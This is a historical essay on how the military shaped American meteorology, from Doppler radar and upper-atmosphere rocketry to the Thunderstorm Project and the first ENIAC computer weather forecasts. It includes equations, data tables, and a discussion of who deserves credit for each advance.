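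From 1977 to 1979 the Air Force, the Weather Service, the FAA and the Oklahoma laboratory tested Doppler radar together. Tornado warnings from the local forecast office, based on ordinary radar and human spotters, came one minute after touchdown. The team with Doppler radar gave 21 minutes' notice, with fewer false alarms. Everyday forecasting has not quite matched this. Brown and Lewis give a typical lead time of 10 to 15 minutes, and only about a fifth of mesocyclones produce tornadoes, compared with two-thirds in the laboratory's early sample.

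The agencies agreed in 1980 to buy a national network. Its radars closely followed the Oklahoma design, but nine of the first 19 programs for interpreting their data came from the Air Force laboratory. Del Greco, in *A History for WSR-88D Level II Data Services*, counts 120 Weather Service sites, 12 FAA sites and 26 Defense Department sites. The military therefore got about a sixth of the sites in a system that mainly warns civilians. It had paid for some essential early work but had not planned such a system, and civilian agencies did much of the work of developing it.

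### The upper atmosphere

Military priorities are much easier to see in upper-atmosphere research. Doel (2024), in *Cold War and Earth Sciences*, explains that officials came to see the natural environment as a space their new weapons would pass through. The Air Force's definition of "upper air" reflected the available vehicles more than any natural boundary. It ran from about 100,000 feet, the limit for balloons, to about 100 miles, the height the Air Force expected captured German V-2 rockets to reach.

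GRD's spending also reflected weapons needs. In 1949 and 1950 the Upper Air Laboratory probably received more than twice as much contract money as the rest of GRD combined. A civilian weather service would have been unlikely to divide the money that way. Doel, who is not an Air Force historian, finds a similar imbalance across the environmental sciences. At the start of the Cold War, earth science ranked second only to physics in government and military funding, while environmental biologists received only occasional support. Some of them, for example, were funded to study whale migrations so that the Navy would not mistake whales for submarines.

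Missile designers needed to know the air's density at each height, because it determines drag. Kenneth Champion's group at GRD measured it with a method from the University of Michigan. A rocket released a sphere, and the group calculated the density from the way the air slowed its fall. From 1953 GRD's Norman Sissenwine organized successive editions of the *U.S. Standard Atmosphere*, a reference model of average conditions at each height. Civilian and military engineers used it.

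The Air Force also needed to understand the ionosphere, because disturbances there could cut off its radio communications. Since the sun creates the ionosphere, GRD paid for solar astronomy. In 1952 it opened the New Mexico observatory that Holzman had defended, which had a telescope built by GRD and Harvard to study the sun's outer atmosphere. Hans Hinteregger used rockets to measure the extreme ultraviolet light that strips electrons from atoms high above the earth. In 1956 two other GRD scientists followed a suggestion from the physicist David Bates and released nitric oxide from a rocket. Sunlight turned the gas into a cloud of charged particles about 95 kilometers up. Hundreds of similar launches followed.

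Some results had little to do with weapons. Christian Junge, a GRD meteorologist, discovered a layer of fine particles in the stratosphere that is now named after him. Other results came from specific military problems. Project Mogul, a secret attempt to detect Soviet missile launches and nuclear tests, needed balloons that could stay up reliably, so New York University developed large polyethylene ones. The Navy then adopted the technology for its Skyhook balloons.

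The most direct link between a weapon and a discovery came from planning for nuclear war. To predict whether its radios and targeting systems would work after bombs had exploded high in the atmosphere, the Air Force had to understand the normal chemistry of the lower ionosphere. In the 1960s Rocco Narcisi launched rockets carrying mass spectrometers, which sort charged particles by mass. He found that the most common positive particles in the lowest part of the ionosphere were clusters of water molecules, and that metals from meteors were important in the chemistry just above. Scientists had thought this region was much simpler. His colleagues used the early results to write a computer program for modeling the natural ionosphere and calculating the effects of nuclear weapons.

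## What did the Thunderstorm Project find?

The Thunderstorm Project found that a thunderstorm consists of short-lived cells that grow, rain and die out, which is still the basic account that meteorologists teach. The civilian Weather Bureau led the project, which observed storms in Florida in 1946 and in Ohio in 1947. The Air Force lent it airplanes, crews and radars.

### Why the agencies wanted storms studied

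Airliners and bombers could not always wait for fair weather. The U.S. Weather Bureau's *A Report on Thunderstorm Conditions Affecting Flight Operations* (1948) reports 56 accidents to commercial and private aircraft between 1938 and 1945 that officials blamed on thunderstorms. That count excludes military losses. Pilots had little reliable advice because so few people had measured anything inside a storm. When the project began, Time magazine wrote that "nobody knows exactly" what a thunderstorm is.

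Braham and Malone write in *Horace Robert Byers*, a memoir of the project's director, that Congress acted under pressure from the airlines and the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, as well as the military. The main supporter in the House was Alfred Bulwinkle of North Carolina. Smithsonian Magazine's *When a Team of Meteorologists and Combat Pilots Set Out to Understand* quotes him calling the problem a "three-dimensional one of baffling complexity".

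Accounts differ on when Congress ordered the study. The National Weather Service says 1945, but Braham and Malone cite a 1946 law, and Bulwinkle's committee report on the bill, *Thunderstorms* (Bulwinkle 1946), dates from April of that year. Byers was already director by August 1945, so the work probably started before the law formally required it. In 1948 Congress passed another act, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, requiring the Weather Bureau to study the inside of hurricanes and other severe storms as well.

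The agencies shared the cost largely by lending people and equipment they already had. The Weather Bureau planned and directed the project and was responsible for the analysis. The Air Force supplied the most expensive items, including the airplanes, crews, radars and bases. NACA provided instruments for measuring gusts and supervised their use, and the Navy contributed ground equipment, electrical measurements and some money. The end of the war had left the services with suitable airplanes and trained people to spare. According to the National Weather Service, the War Department ranked the project second in priority only to the atomic bomb tests at Bikini.

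### Flying through the storms

Horace Byers, the director, was a University of Chicago meteorologist who had studied under Rossby at MIT and taught airline crews about fronts. Roscoe Braham, a graduate student, became the senior analyst. The project started near Orlando because Florida has the most thunderstorms in the country, then moved to Wilmington, Ohio, where cold fronts and lines of storms were more common. Both places had military airfields.

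The project flew the P-61 Black Widow, a sturdy two-engine night fighter with its own radar. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, counts ten in Florida, and about 13 flew in Ohio. Five at a time flew through a storm almost simultaneously, one above another, at heights from about 5,000 to 25,000 feet, while a controller at a ground radar steered them. Braham later recalled that crews were not to avoid a storm for looking too big.

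Automatic weather stations, 55 in Florida and 62 in Ohio, recorded conditions on the ground. The Ohio stations stood about two miles apart, far closer together than ordinary weather stations. Balloons measured the surrounding air. The project also borrowed three gliders, which made 141 flights. According to HistoryNet, a storm over Florida carried one of them from 4,000 to 22,700 feet, a national altitude record for two-seat gliders.

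To measure the vertical wind, the pilots did as little as possible. They set the airplane for level flight at a slow cruising speed and let the storm move it. Sudden accelerations revealed gusts, which were typically between 30 and 300 feet across. Slower changes in altitude revealed drafts, the larger currents that could extend through thousands of feet. The calculation for a draft is simple:

change in altitude = speed of the draft × time spent in it

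An airplane flying at 150 miles per hour crosses a mile-wide updraft in 24 seconds. If it gains 600 feet on the way, the air is rising at 25 feet per second. Instruments recorded every movement of the controls, so analysts could discard the parts of a flight where the pilot had intervened.

The U.S. Weather Bureau reported 1,363 passes through storms on 76 missions, with no serious accident. The airplanes spent 70 hours in cloud, or about three minutes per pass. AOPA gives 1,362 passes and 76 storms, probably counting only the storms that airplanes entered. Analysts also selected 179 storms that had crossed the ground stations. Scientists at Chicago worked through the records by hand until May 1949, and Byers and Braham published the full results that year in a 287-page book, *The Thunderstorm*.

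### The life of a cell

Braham noticed that strong downdrafts formed right next to strong updrafts, and that the pair went through a regular cycle. He called each pair a thunderstorm cell. A storm usually contains several cells, each at its own point in the cycle. *Historical Overview of Severe Convective Storms Research* (Doswell, 2007) credits the discovery mainly to combining radar with airplanes flying at different altitudes. Radar showed where the rain was, and the airplanes showed which way the air was moving there.

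An ordinary cell is a few kilometers across. In the **cumulus stage**, which lasts perhaps 10 to 15 minutes, air rises throughout the cloud. The rising air cools, and some of its water vapor condenses into droplets, releasing heat that keeps the air warmer and lighter than its surroundings. But the cell also draws in a lot of cooler, drier air through its sides. The balloon measurements suggested that more air entered this way than through the base. This mixing leaves the updraft only slightly warmer than the air around it, and therefore easy to reverse.

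Rain reaches the ground in the **mature stage**, which lasts roughly 15 to 30 minutes. When the drops become too heavy for the updraft to hold, they fall and drag air down with them. Some of the water evaporates into the dry air that has mixed in, which cools the air. The air becomes colder and denser than its surroundings and sinks faster. The cell is most violent while it has an updraft and a downdraft side by side.

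The downdraft then spreads through the lower part of the cell and cuts off the supply of warm, moist air. In the **dissipating stage**, which the project at first called the anvil stage, air sinks gently throughout the lower cloud. With no updraft to make more rain, both the rain and the downdraft it drives weaken. The cell is usually gone within about an hour of when it started growing.

A storm can outlast its cells because the cold air spreads along the ground like a small cold front, pushing under the warm air ahead and lifting it, which can start new cells. The edge of this cold air brings a sudden wind. In Ohio the wind typically jumped from 4 or 5 miles per hour to 18 within seconds, and in one storm it reached 62. Such shifts had apparently caused ten of the 56 accidents, since they can give an airplane a sudden tailwind during landing or takeoff.

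The Florida flights gave these averages:

| Height (feet) | Mean updraft (feet per second) | Mean downdraft (feet per second) | Passes with heavy turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 17 | 19 | 23% |
| 11,000 | 24 | 18 | 20% |
| 16,000 | 24 | 21 | 28% |
| 21,000 | 24 | 17 | 25% |
| 26,000 | 25 | 22 | 21% |

Updrafts averaged about 5 to 8 meters per second, and the fastest exceeded 27 meters per second (90 feet per second). A single updraft could lift an airplane as much as 6,000 feet.

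### What pilots could use

Some findings contradicted what pilots had learned. Older flying manuals said the air was smoothest in heavy rain because the weight of the water steadied it. In the Ohio reports, crews met heavy turbulence in about 26 percent of cases of heavy rain but only 4 percent of cases of light rain. Most airplanes also could not fly over a storm. Of 185 storms that a radar measured on 11 days in Ohio, more than half reached above 35,000 feet, and the tallest reached 56,000. The sample left out clouds with tops below 25,000 feet, which the project did not count as thunderstorms.

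The strongest gusts, the worst icing and most of the lightning strikes occurred near or somewhat above the freezing level, at around 16,000 feet. Lightning hit the airplanes 21 times and mostly left small holes in the skin. The pilots considered fighting a draft more dangerous than riding it, because trying to hold altitude could stall the airplane or put it into a spiral dive. However, air traffic rules required pilots to stay at their assigned altitude.

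The project also tested a way to forecast turbulence that J. J. George had developed at Eastern Air Lines. A forecaster used a balloon sounding to estimate how much warmer the air rising in a cloud would be than the air outside. The greater the difference, the stronger the gusts should be. On 26 days of flights, the best fit was:

strongest gust (feet per second) = 10.6 + 3.1 × temperature difference (°C)

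A difference of 5 degrees would thus mean a gust of about 26 feet per second. The correlation was 0.64, so the temperature difference accounted for only about 40 percent of the variation from day to day. The difference did not help predict how often gusts would occur.

Radar was more useful. The project showed that radar could guide airplanes around the dangerous parts of a storm, and Braham and Malone say this did much to persuade manufacturers to develop sets for routine use on airplanes. Braham was describing his own project, but it did show airlines what such a set could do.

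### What the flights missed

The project studied summer storms in two states, and most of them were not severe. The U.S. Weather Bureau acknowledged in 1948 that both sites were far from the part of the country with the most hail. It also warned that the crews had grown used to storms, so their descriptions of the weather probably became milder as the flights went on. This did not affect the gust instruments' readings.

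The biggest omission was the supercell, a storm with a rotating updraft that can last for hours. Supercells produce most of the strongest tornadoes. The British meteorologist Keith Browning identified them in the early 1960s. They form where the wind changes greatly with height. The wind carries much of the rain away from the updraft, so the downdraft does not quickly cut off the warm air as it does in an ordinary cell. The Air Force's Doppler radar detected a supercell's rotation in the Marblehead storm of 1968.

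The National Weather Service says the project's model of the life cycle has needed little modification, which is fair for an ordinary cell. But the project wrongly concluded that all thunderstorms were fundamentally similar. Course notes from Colorado State University now divide storms into single cells, multicell storms and supercells. The 1949 model describes single cells well and also explains much about multicell storms, where old cells set off new ones.

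The airplanes also flew too high to measure one of the worst dangers to airliners, downdrafts that stay strong almost to the surface and then burst outward. These can bring down an airplane that is landing. The project's lowest airplanes flew at 5,000 or 6,000 feet, and the Weather Bureau was reassured that no downdraft had brought any of them dangerously close to the ground. Ted Fujita, a Japanese scientist whom Byers had brought to Chicago in the early 1950s, called these low, strong downdrafts downbursts. In a 1977 paper, Byers's last, he and Fujita analyzed an airliner crash caused by a downburst.

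### A practical need and a scientific question

Pilots needed to know almost exactly what scientists wanted to know about ordinary storms. The project's advisers decided that it must first work out the physical structure of a thunderstorm, because only then could anyone judge the effects on an airplane. Engineers had no existing theory to apply. Byers was already interested in thunderstorms. He had been curious about them since 1929, when he watched lightning from a train crossing the Great Plains, and had begun a study of storm rainfall while at the Weather Bureau. He could hardly have answered his questions about them without the military's airplanes and radars.

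In *Thunderstorm Origins, Morphology, and Dynamics*, Edwin Kessler, the first director of the Oklahoma storms laboratory, calls the Thunderstorm Project's findings the first accurate description of the details of thunderstorms. The project does not fit very well with a 1958 complaint by a National Academy of Sciences committee, recounted by UCAR, that government money for meteorology, most of it military, went to applied rather than basic research.

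The practical need had more influence over which storms the project studied. Scientists mainly interested in tornadoes would have gone to the Plains in spring, but tornadoes had long been an unwelcome subject for American weather officials. In the 1880s an Army officer, John Finley, collected tornado reports and tried to forecast tornadoes until his commander ordered him to stop. Brooks, Doswell and colleagues say in *A Century of Progress in Severe Convective Storm Research and Forecasting* (2019) that the Weather Bureau then kept the word "tornado" out of its forecasts until 1952, and that this also discouraged research.

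The Air Force changed its mind after a tornado wrecked aircraft at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma in March 1948. It told two officers, Ernest Fawbush and Robert Miller, to find a way to forecast tornadoes, and they issued a forecast for one within days. In 1951 the Weather Bureau set up a network of ground stations on the Plains, which its scientist Morris Tepper wanted to use to test his idea that tornadoes formed where sudden jumps in air pressure crossed. The data did not support him, but Doswell writes that the network had a lasting influence on storm research. The Air Force's Geophysics Research Directorate paid for Fujita (1955), a study of squall lines, which are long rows of storms much larger than the individual cells Byers and Braham had described.

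## How were the first computer weather forecasts made, and why did the Navy pay?

In the summer of 1946, the Navy began funding a group of theorists in Princeton, New Jersey, to forecast the weather with an electronic computer that nobody had built yet. Their Meteorology Project made the first computer forecasts in 1950, on a machine borrowed from the Army, and lasted until 1956. The Navy probably paid because it wanted better forecasts and because the mathematician John von Neumann was offering methods that would be useful for many other problems. Some of the people involved also hoped to control the weather.

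The project belonged to the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research institute where von Neumann was a professor. The Institute is in the same town as Princeton University but is separate from it, although *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) places it at the university.

### Predicting the weather and controlling it

The idea of weather control came from Vladimir Zworykin, an engineer at the electronics company RCA who had helped develop television. In the talk *Numerical Weather Prediction from The Mind of von Neumann to Reality*, the National Weather Service meteorologist Martin describes an 11-page draft that Zworykin wrote in October 1945 with advice from von Neumann. Zworykin proposed using computers first to predict the weather and then to change it. A history journal reprinted the draft in 2008 as *Outline of Weather Proposal October 1945*.

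Nobody could sensibly interfere with the atmosphere without first predicting how it would respond. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes* explains that, short of trying an intervention, the only hope of finding out was a computer model. Von Neumann therefore thought that anyone interested in controlling the atmosphere should pay for research on predicting it.

Some officers were interested in both forecasting and controlling the weather. Fleming, in *The Climate Engineers*, quotes General George Kenney, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers in the late 1940s, as saying that the first nation to plot air masses accurately and control rainfall would "dominate the globe". History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather Forecast by Electronic Computer* quotes an account saying that von Neumann, a committed anti-Communist,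 hoped weather control might become a weapon. The account gives the example of a drought that would ruin Soviet harvests, though this example may be the later writer's rather than von Neumann's.

Von Neumann grew more worried about weather control. In the 1950s he warned that intervening in the climate could lead to "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined" (Fleming, 2009, *Climate Engineering is Untested and Dangerous*). The hope of control probably helped the project win attention, but it had little visible effect on the research, which was about forecasting from the start. RCA was supposed to supply memory tubes for the new computer but took too long, and Martin concludes that neither Zworykin nor RCA had any effect on the machine or the forecasts.

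### What von Neumann, Rossby and the Navy wanted

Von Neumann had been interested in turbulent fluids since the mid-1930s. Their equations were usually too hard to solve exactly, but he saw that a fast enough machine could approximate the solutions with arithmetic. During the war he did this kind of calculation for the atomic bomb. By late 1945 he was planning his own computer at the Institute, and according to Harper (2003), in *How did Scandinavian Visitors to the U.S. Contribute to NWP Development?*, he needed a scientific problem hard enough to show what it could do.

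Von Neumann had several problems to choose from, but weather was an especially good one. Philip Thompson, a meteorologist who worked on the project, recalled that von Neumann considered it "the most complex, interactive, and highly nonlinear problem" anyone had conceived of. In a nonlinear problem, effects do not simply add up. The wind, for example, carries along the patterns of wind and pressure that determine how it will blow next. The public could also understand and welcome a weather forecast, unlike most of the early computers' work on weapons.

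Carl-Gustaf Rossby had different reasons for supporting the project. In 1939 he had used a simple equation to explain the long waves in the winds that circle the globe at middle latitudes. With a computer, meteorologists could test whether such theories predicted actual weather. The project also fit his long campaign to make meteorology more mathematical.

Von Neumann wrote most of the proposal, with help from Rossby. On May 8, 1946, the Institute sent it to the Navy's Office of Research and Inventions, which became the Office of Naval Research (ONR) later that year. The proposal promised a computer 50,000 to 100,000 times faster than existing methods. It called the physics of the weather one of the most important fields to study with the machine and gave the "highest priority" to turbulent fluids. In June, the Navy agreed to pay.

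The Navy would have seen at least two good reasons to fund the proposal. The fleet needed forecasts for the open ocean, where there were few observations, and a method based on physics might help where forecasters lacked long experience of the local weather. Ships, aircraft and explosions also involve moving fluids, so better ways of calculating fluid flow would be useful even if the forecasts failed. Daniel Rex, who handled the proposal for the Navy, knew meteorology, which must have helped. He later earned a doctorate in the subject under Rossby.

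According to Harper, the Navy, the Weather Bureau and the Air Force jointly funded and supported the project. The Army lent its computer for the 1950 forecasts at the Weather Bureau's request. The Bureau also provided weather maps and the help of a staff member, Joseph Smagorinsky.

### Who deserves the credit

The project started slowly. Rossby declined to lead it, and Harry Wexler, the Weather Bureau's head of research, ran it from a distance for two years. Thompson, then a young Army Air Forces weather officer, came to the Institute in late 1946 and kept the work going there. He later worked on computer forecasting for the Air Force's Geophysics Research Directorate.

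Jule Charney did the most to solve the scientific problem. He had recently finished his doctorate at UCLA and was visiting Rossby in August 1946, when the Institute held a conference to introduce the project to leading meteorologists. Rossby arranged for him to attend, and he met von Neumann there. Charney turned down an offer to join that year and took a research fellowship, during which he worked out how to simplify the equations. He came to the Institute in 1948 and soon became the group's leader.

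William Aspray and Frederik Nebeker, in two well-known histories, give von Neumann most of the credit for starting and leading the project. Harper disagrees and gives more weight to Rossby, Charney and a series of Scandinavian visitors, whom Charney invited with Rossby's support. Many of the Americans available were mathematicians and physicists who had learned meteorology during the war, and they could handle the equations but had little feel for how the atmosphere behaves. Experienced American forecasters had that feel but usually lacked the theory. Harper argues that the Scandinavians, whom she calls a "tag-team", had both and were therefore best able to judge whether a computer's picture of the atmosphere was realistic.

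Martin argues the opposite. Meteorologists were skeptical about computer forecasting in 1945, and few knew the mathematics needed to turn equations into arithmetic, which von Neumann had been doing for nearly ten years. In 1948 he and Charney discussed the equations in long letters, one of 26 typed pages and another of 23 handwritten pages. Von Neumann was also responsible for the numerical methods, and he telephoned several times during the 1950 runs to check on progress.

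Martin is surely right that the project would not have happened in 1946 without von Neumann, because nobody else had both the computer and the connections. But that does not really conflict with Harper's argument, which is mostly about why the project succeeded. Von Neumann's skill with numerical methods would not have been enough to solve the full equations on the machines of the time, so the group needed a meteorologist to decide what to leave out of them.

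### The barotropic equation

Charney's plan was to start with a very simple model and make it more realistic in stages. The simplest was the barotropic model, which treats the atmosphere as a single layer and ignores the temperature contrasts that give storms much of their energy. Its equation is:

d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

The terms have these meanings:

- ζ (zeta) is the relative vorticity, the rate at which the air is spinning around a vertical axis, as measured from the ground. In the Northern Hemisphere it is positive for the counterclockwise spin of a low and negative for the clockwise spin of a high.
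- f is the spin the air has because the earth is turning. It equals twice the earth's rotation rate times the sine of the latitude, so it is zero at the equator and greatest at the pole.
- d/dt is the rate of change over time for a particular parcel of air, as it moves with the wind.

The equation therefore means that each parcel keeps the same total spin wherever it goes. Suppose air with no relative spin moves from 45 to 60 degrees north. Its f rises from about 1.03 to 1.26 ten-thousandths per second, so its ζ must fall from zero to −0.23. The air then turns clockwise, which bends its path back toward the south. If it passes south of its starting latitude, it turns counterclockwise and heads north again. Rossby explained the long waves by this north-south oscillation.

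To use the equation in a forecast, the group needed only the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. That height is usually around 5.5 kilometers. At that level, winds outside the tropics blow roughly along the lines of equal height, and faster where the lines are closer together, so the group could calculate the winds from a map of heights, and the spin from the winds. The barotropic model therefore required much less data than Bjerknes's approach, which had needed seven quantities at every level.

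The calculation went as follows:

1. Work out the wind and the total spin at every grid point from the map of heights.
2. Calculate how fast the wind is bringing in air with more or less spin. This gives the rate at which the spin at each point is changing.
3. Find the change in heights that matches this change in spin.
4. Use it to project the heights forward by one time step, then start again.

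The third step is the hardest because the height at each point depends on the spin at all the others. Von Neumann carried it out by breaking the pattern into simple waves, solving for each wave and adding the results. This method suited a computer with very little memory.

The group also had to decide how to treat the edges of its map, since the atmosphere continues beyond them. Charney had found that large-scale influences travel at roughly the speed of the wind, so errors from the edge would not spread far in a day. Charney, Fjörtoft and von Neumann (1950) showed in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* that they had to specify the height all along the edge and the spin wherever air was flowing in. They left the outermost strips of the map out of their published forecasts.

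### Why fast waves forced short steps

The barotropic equation also avoided the very short time steps that would have made the full equations impractical. Equations that allow gravity waves, which had spoiled Richardson's forecast, require such short steps even when the waves are small.

In a calculation on a grid, each new value depends on the values at neighboring points. If a wave can cross more than one grid interval in a single step, it comes from points that the calculation has not taken into account. Small errors then grow at every step until they swamp the forecast. Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy published the rule for avoiding this in 1928, six years after Richardson's book. For a wave that can travel in any direction across a square grid, it is:

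longest safe step = grid spacing ÷ (√2 × wave speed)

The grid that the group used in 1950 had points 736 kilometers apart at the North Pole but only 494 kilometers apart at 20 degrees north, because of the way a flat map stretches the earth's surface. The smallest spacing sets the limit. The fastest gravity waves travel at about 300 meters per second, so:

494,000 meters ÷ (1.414 × 300 meters per second) ≈ 1,160 seconds, or about 19 minutes

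Charney and colleagues put the limit on each time step at roughly "15 minutes or less". A one-day forecast would then have needed nearly 100 steps, which they considered formidable for the computer they had.

Charney avoided this problem by removing the gravity waves from the equations. He estimated the size of every term for weather systems that are thousands of kilometers across and change over days. On this scale, the force from differences in pressure nearly balances the effect of the earth's rotation. Charney kept the terms that describe this balance and its slow changes, and dropped the small ones that allow gravity waves. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch 2008) explains that this also removed the need to know how fast air was spreading out or piling up horizontally, which could not be calculated accurately from the observations.

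The fastest remaining motions were the winds and the weather systems. At 30 meters per second, a tenth of the speed of the gravity waves, the formula above allows steps of more than three hours. The group started with one-hour steps, then tried two and three hours. The forecasts were practically identical, and with three-hour steps a 24-hour forecast took only eight steps.

Charney and colleagues chose to use the filtered equations, though they had come to suspect that the original equations would also work if the time steps were short enough. Gravity waves would then appear only as a small wobble around the correct large-scale flow. But the group did not have the computing power for this, and the wobble would have made it harder to see whether the air kept its spin.

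### Thirty-three days at Aberdeen

The group meant to use von Neumann's computer, but it was late. Francis Reichelderfer, the chief of the Weather Bureau, arranged for them to instead use ENIAC, a computer at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories in Aberdeen, Maryland. The Army had paid for ENIAC to calculate how to aim artillery, but its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. It weighed 30 tons, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and usually broke down every few hours.

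The ENIAC could hold only 20 ten-digit numbers in its working memory, but the forecast grid had 304 points (19 by 16). The machine therefore punched its intermediate results onto cards, which people sorted, combined and fed back in. Lynch counts 14 punch-card operations in each time step, so a one-day forecast in three-hour steps needed 112 operations. With 15-minute steps, it would have needed more than 1,300, assuming the same number per step.

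Five meteorologists arrived on March 5, 1950: Charney, Smagorinsky, the Norwegian Ragnar Fjörtoft, John Freeman, and George Platzman of the University of Chicago. They worked day and night for 33 days, with a few short breaks, and completed four 24-hour forecasts. They spent much of the time finding mistakes in the program and waiting for repairs.

Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the team could only just keep up with the weather. The first took longer because the computer kept breaking down, according to NOAA's *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*. The four forecasts required about 100,000 punch cards and a million multiplications and divisions, and the preliminary experiments roughly doubled both figures. Von Neumann estimated that a person with a desk calculator would have needed five years. Much of the computing time went into handling cards, and the group thought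 it could halve the time per forecast with more practice. Two years later, von Neumann's computer made the same prediction in five minutes.

Women did much of the work but received little credit. Klara von Neumann, John's wife, taught the meteorologists how to program the ENIAC and checked the final code. Smithsonian Magazine reports that most, and perhaps all, of the computer's operators were women. Before the runs began, Norma Gilbarg, Ellen-Kristine Eliassen and Margaret Smagorinsky spent hundreds of hours working through equations by hand. Smagorinsky was the first woman the Weather Bureau hired as a statistician.

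### How good were the forecasts?

The group chose four days from early 1949 on which large weather systems were changing over North America or Europe, where there were enough observations to check the results. The forecast from January 5 was "uniformly poor". It moved a big storm over the United States too slowly and distorted its shape. The forecast from January 30 was better, and correctly showed a trough of low pressure over the American West moving and strengthening. The forecast from January 31 was the best, and correctly predicted that northwesterly winds over the North Sea would turn and spread into southwestern Europe. On February 13 most of the changes were over the Atlantic and the west coast of North America, where data were so scarce that the forecast was hard to make and to check.

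Charney and colleagues acknowledged that 16 of 20 troughs moved too slowly in their forecasts. The grid was so coarse that it could hardly represent some storms. The starting maps also caused errors because the people who drew them paid more attention to wind direction than to wind speed. Other errors came from leaving out temperature contrasts. For January 30, the group calculated how heights would start to change in a model that included these contrasts, and the result was much closer to what happened to a trough over eastern North America.

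In 1950 the group judged the forecasts mainly by eye. Lynch later repeated them with the same method, using modern reconstructions of the weather on those dates. He compared each one with a persistence forecast, which assumes that nothing will change. The typical error in height is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The S1 score measures errors in the differences in height between neighboring places, and lower values are better on both measures.

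| Forecast from | Typical height error, computer (meters) | Typical height error, persistence (meters) | S1 score, computer | S1 score, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 5 | 113 | 95 | 61 | 62 |
| January 30 | 99 | 115 | 46 | 63 |
| January 31 | 93 | 89 | 46 | 58 |
| February 13 | 82 | 81 | 39 | 50 |

By the simpler measure, persistence (assuming no change) would have beaten the computer on three of the four days, though only narrowly on two of them. By S1 score, however, the computer clearly beat persistence on three days and about equaled it on the other.

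The two measures disagree partly because the computer's heights tended to be too high or too low across the whole map. On February 13, for example, they were 39 meters too high on average, compared with one meter for persistence. Without that offset, the computer's typical error would have been about 72 meters, clearly better than persistence at 81. A uniform error does not change the height differences between places, so it does not affect the S1 score. Those differences drive the wind, so S1 is arguably the better test of a forecast for pilots. But the offset was a real error, and four chosen days are too few to show how well the method would have done over a whole winter.

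Lynch also tried a slightly more accurate version of the equation, which the group could in principle have used. It reduced the typical height error on all four days and made the computer forecast for January 31 narrowly better than persistence, but the January 5 forecast was still poor.

Charney sent the results to Richardson, who was near the end of his life. Richardson asked his wife, Dorothy, to judge from the maps whether the computer had done better than a forecast of no change. She thought it had done slightly better on average, and she clearly favored the forecast for January 31. Richardson called the work "an enormous scientific advance" on his own attempt. The forecasts were not yet very useful, but a computer had started with real observations and produced a plausible picture of the next day's weather.

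The results were also better than many meteorologists, including Charney, had expected from such a simple equation. This was partly luck. Yang points out that the barotropic model's assumptions suited the weather over the eastern United States better than the more complicated weather that reaches Britain from the Atlantic. The results encouraged the American weather services to consider using computers for daily forecasts, which proved harder than they had hoped.

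### An open result from a Navy contract

The Navy did not keep the method secret. The group published it in November 1950 in *Tellus*, a journal that Rossby had recently started in Sweden. The paper included the equation, the method of solving it and a frank account of what had gone wrong. A footnote on the first page gave the ONR contract number, and the group thanked the Army in the text for the use of the ENIAC.

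Foreign scientists soon made use of it. In Japan, Shigekata Syono set up a group at Tokyo University to work on computer forecasting, although money was so short that many of his students took jobs as tutors. One of them, Kanzaburo Gambo, began writing to Charney, who could offer him a place at the Institute as well as advice. Gambo worked there from 1952 to 1954.

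## How did computer forecasting become a daily service?

On July 1, 1954, the Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy founded the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit to turn the Princeton experiments into daily forecasts. The unit issued its first operational forecast on May 6, 1955, but its forecasts were of little use for almost three years. They improved after the unit went back to the simple barotropic model and corrected its errors. By about 1960, computer forecasts were starting to be more accurate than those made by human forecasters, at least for conditions several kilometers up.

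### Three services and one computer

The 1950 forecasts on the ENIAC covered only four days, too few to justify a daily service. The Air Force wanted a longer test. Philip Thompson's group at its Geophysics Research Directorate (GRD) compared models on a month of data. In 1953 GRD had a joint project on computer forecasting with the Air Weather Service, which made the Air Force's forecasts. By then the leaders of the Air Weather Service had concluded that the method was ready for daily use, and they were among the strongest supporters of a joint unit, perhaps the strongest.

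The decision belonged to the Joint Meteorological Committee, which included the heads of the three weather services and came under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The civilian Weather Bureau therefore took up computer forecasting through a military committee. Yang recounts that the committee appointed a subcommittee in late 1952 to study the idea. In the summer of 1953, the subcommittee recommended a joint unit but warned that the work would be slow and difficult.

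Yang dates the unit to July 1, 1953, when the subcommittee had barely finished its work. *The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System* (White, Yang and Tallapragada, 2018) and *Symposium on the 50th Anniversary of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction* (Carey, Uccellini and Morone, 2005) both give 1954, which is almost certainly right.

The three services paid for the unit jointly and supplied equal numbers of staff, so civilians worked alongside officers in Suitland, Maryland. The director, George Cressman, later became chief of the Weather Bureau. Sharing made sense because all three services wanted forecasts of the upper air, and few people knew how to produce them by computer. But Harper (2004) points out in *From ad hoc committee to (almost) operational NWP* that the unit had to find a computer, a building, money and people, combine three institutional cultures, and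 deal with federal officials who did not always understand what it needed.

At first the unit issued forecasts that people had made by hand. According to NCEP's *Our History*, a short account by the unit's civilian successor, the joint committee then directed the unit to work toward daily computer forecasts. Yang instead credits the unit itself with this decision. Developing tools for forecasters to use when they liked would have been safer, because a daily forecast had to be ready on time and anyone could compare it with the next day's weather.

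### A disappointing start

The Weather Bureau bought an IBM 701 for the unit in February 1955. It was the last of the 19 that IBM produced, and the company assembled it from spare parts. It could theoretically do 1,000 operations per second but managed about 300. The staff had spent part of late 1954 developing their programs on a 701 at IBM's headquarters.

The unit chose a model that Jule Charney had developed at Princeton as its first. It was baroclinic, meaning it included the temperature contrasts that the barotropic model left out, and it followed the air at three levels instead of one. The vertical distance between two pressure levels is greater where the air between them is warmer, so a model with several levels contains information about temperature. It can therefore represent warm air rising and cold air sinking as a storm grows. The barotropic model can move an existing storm but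 cannot strengthen it this way.

The three-level model should have been better, but forecasters found it of very little use. The unit replaced it with a two-level model by Thompson and his colleague Lawrence Gates, which also failed. By mid-1955 the unit was producing forecasts twice a day, but NOAA acknowledges that they were not nearly as good as the ones people made by hand.

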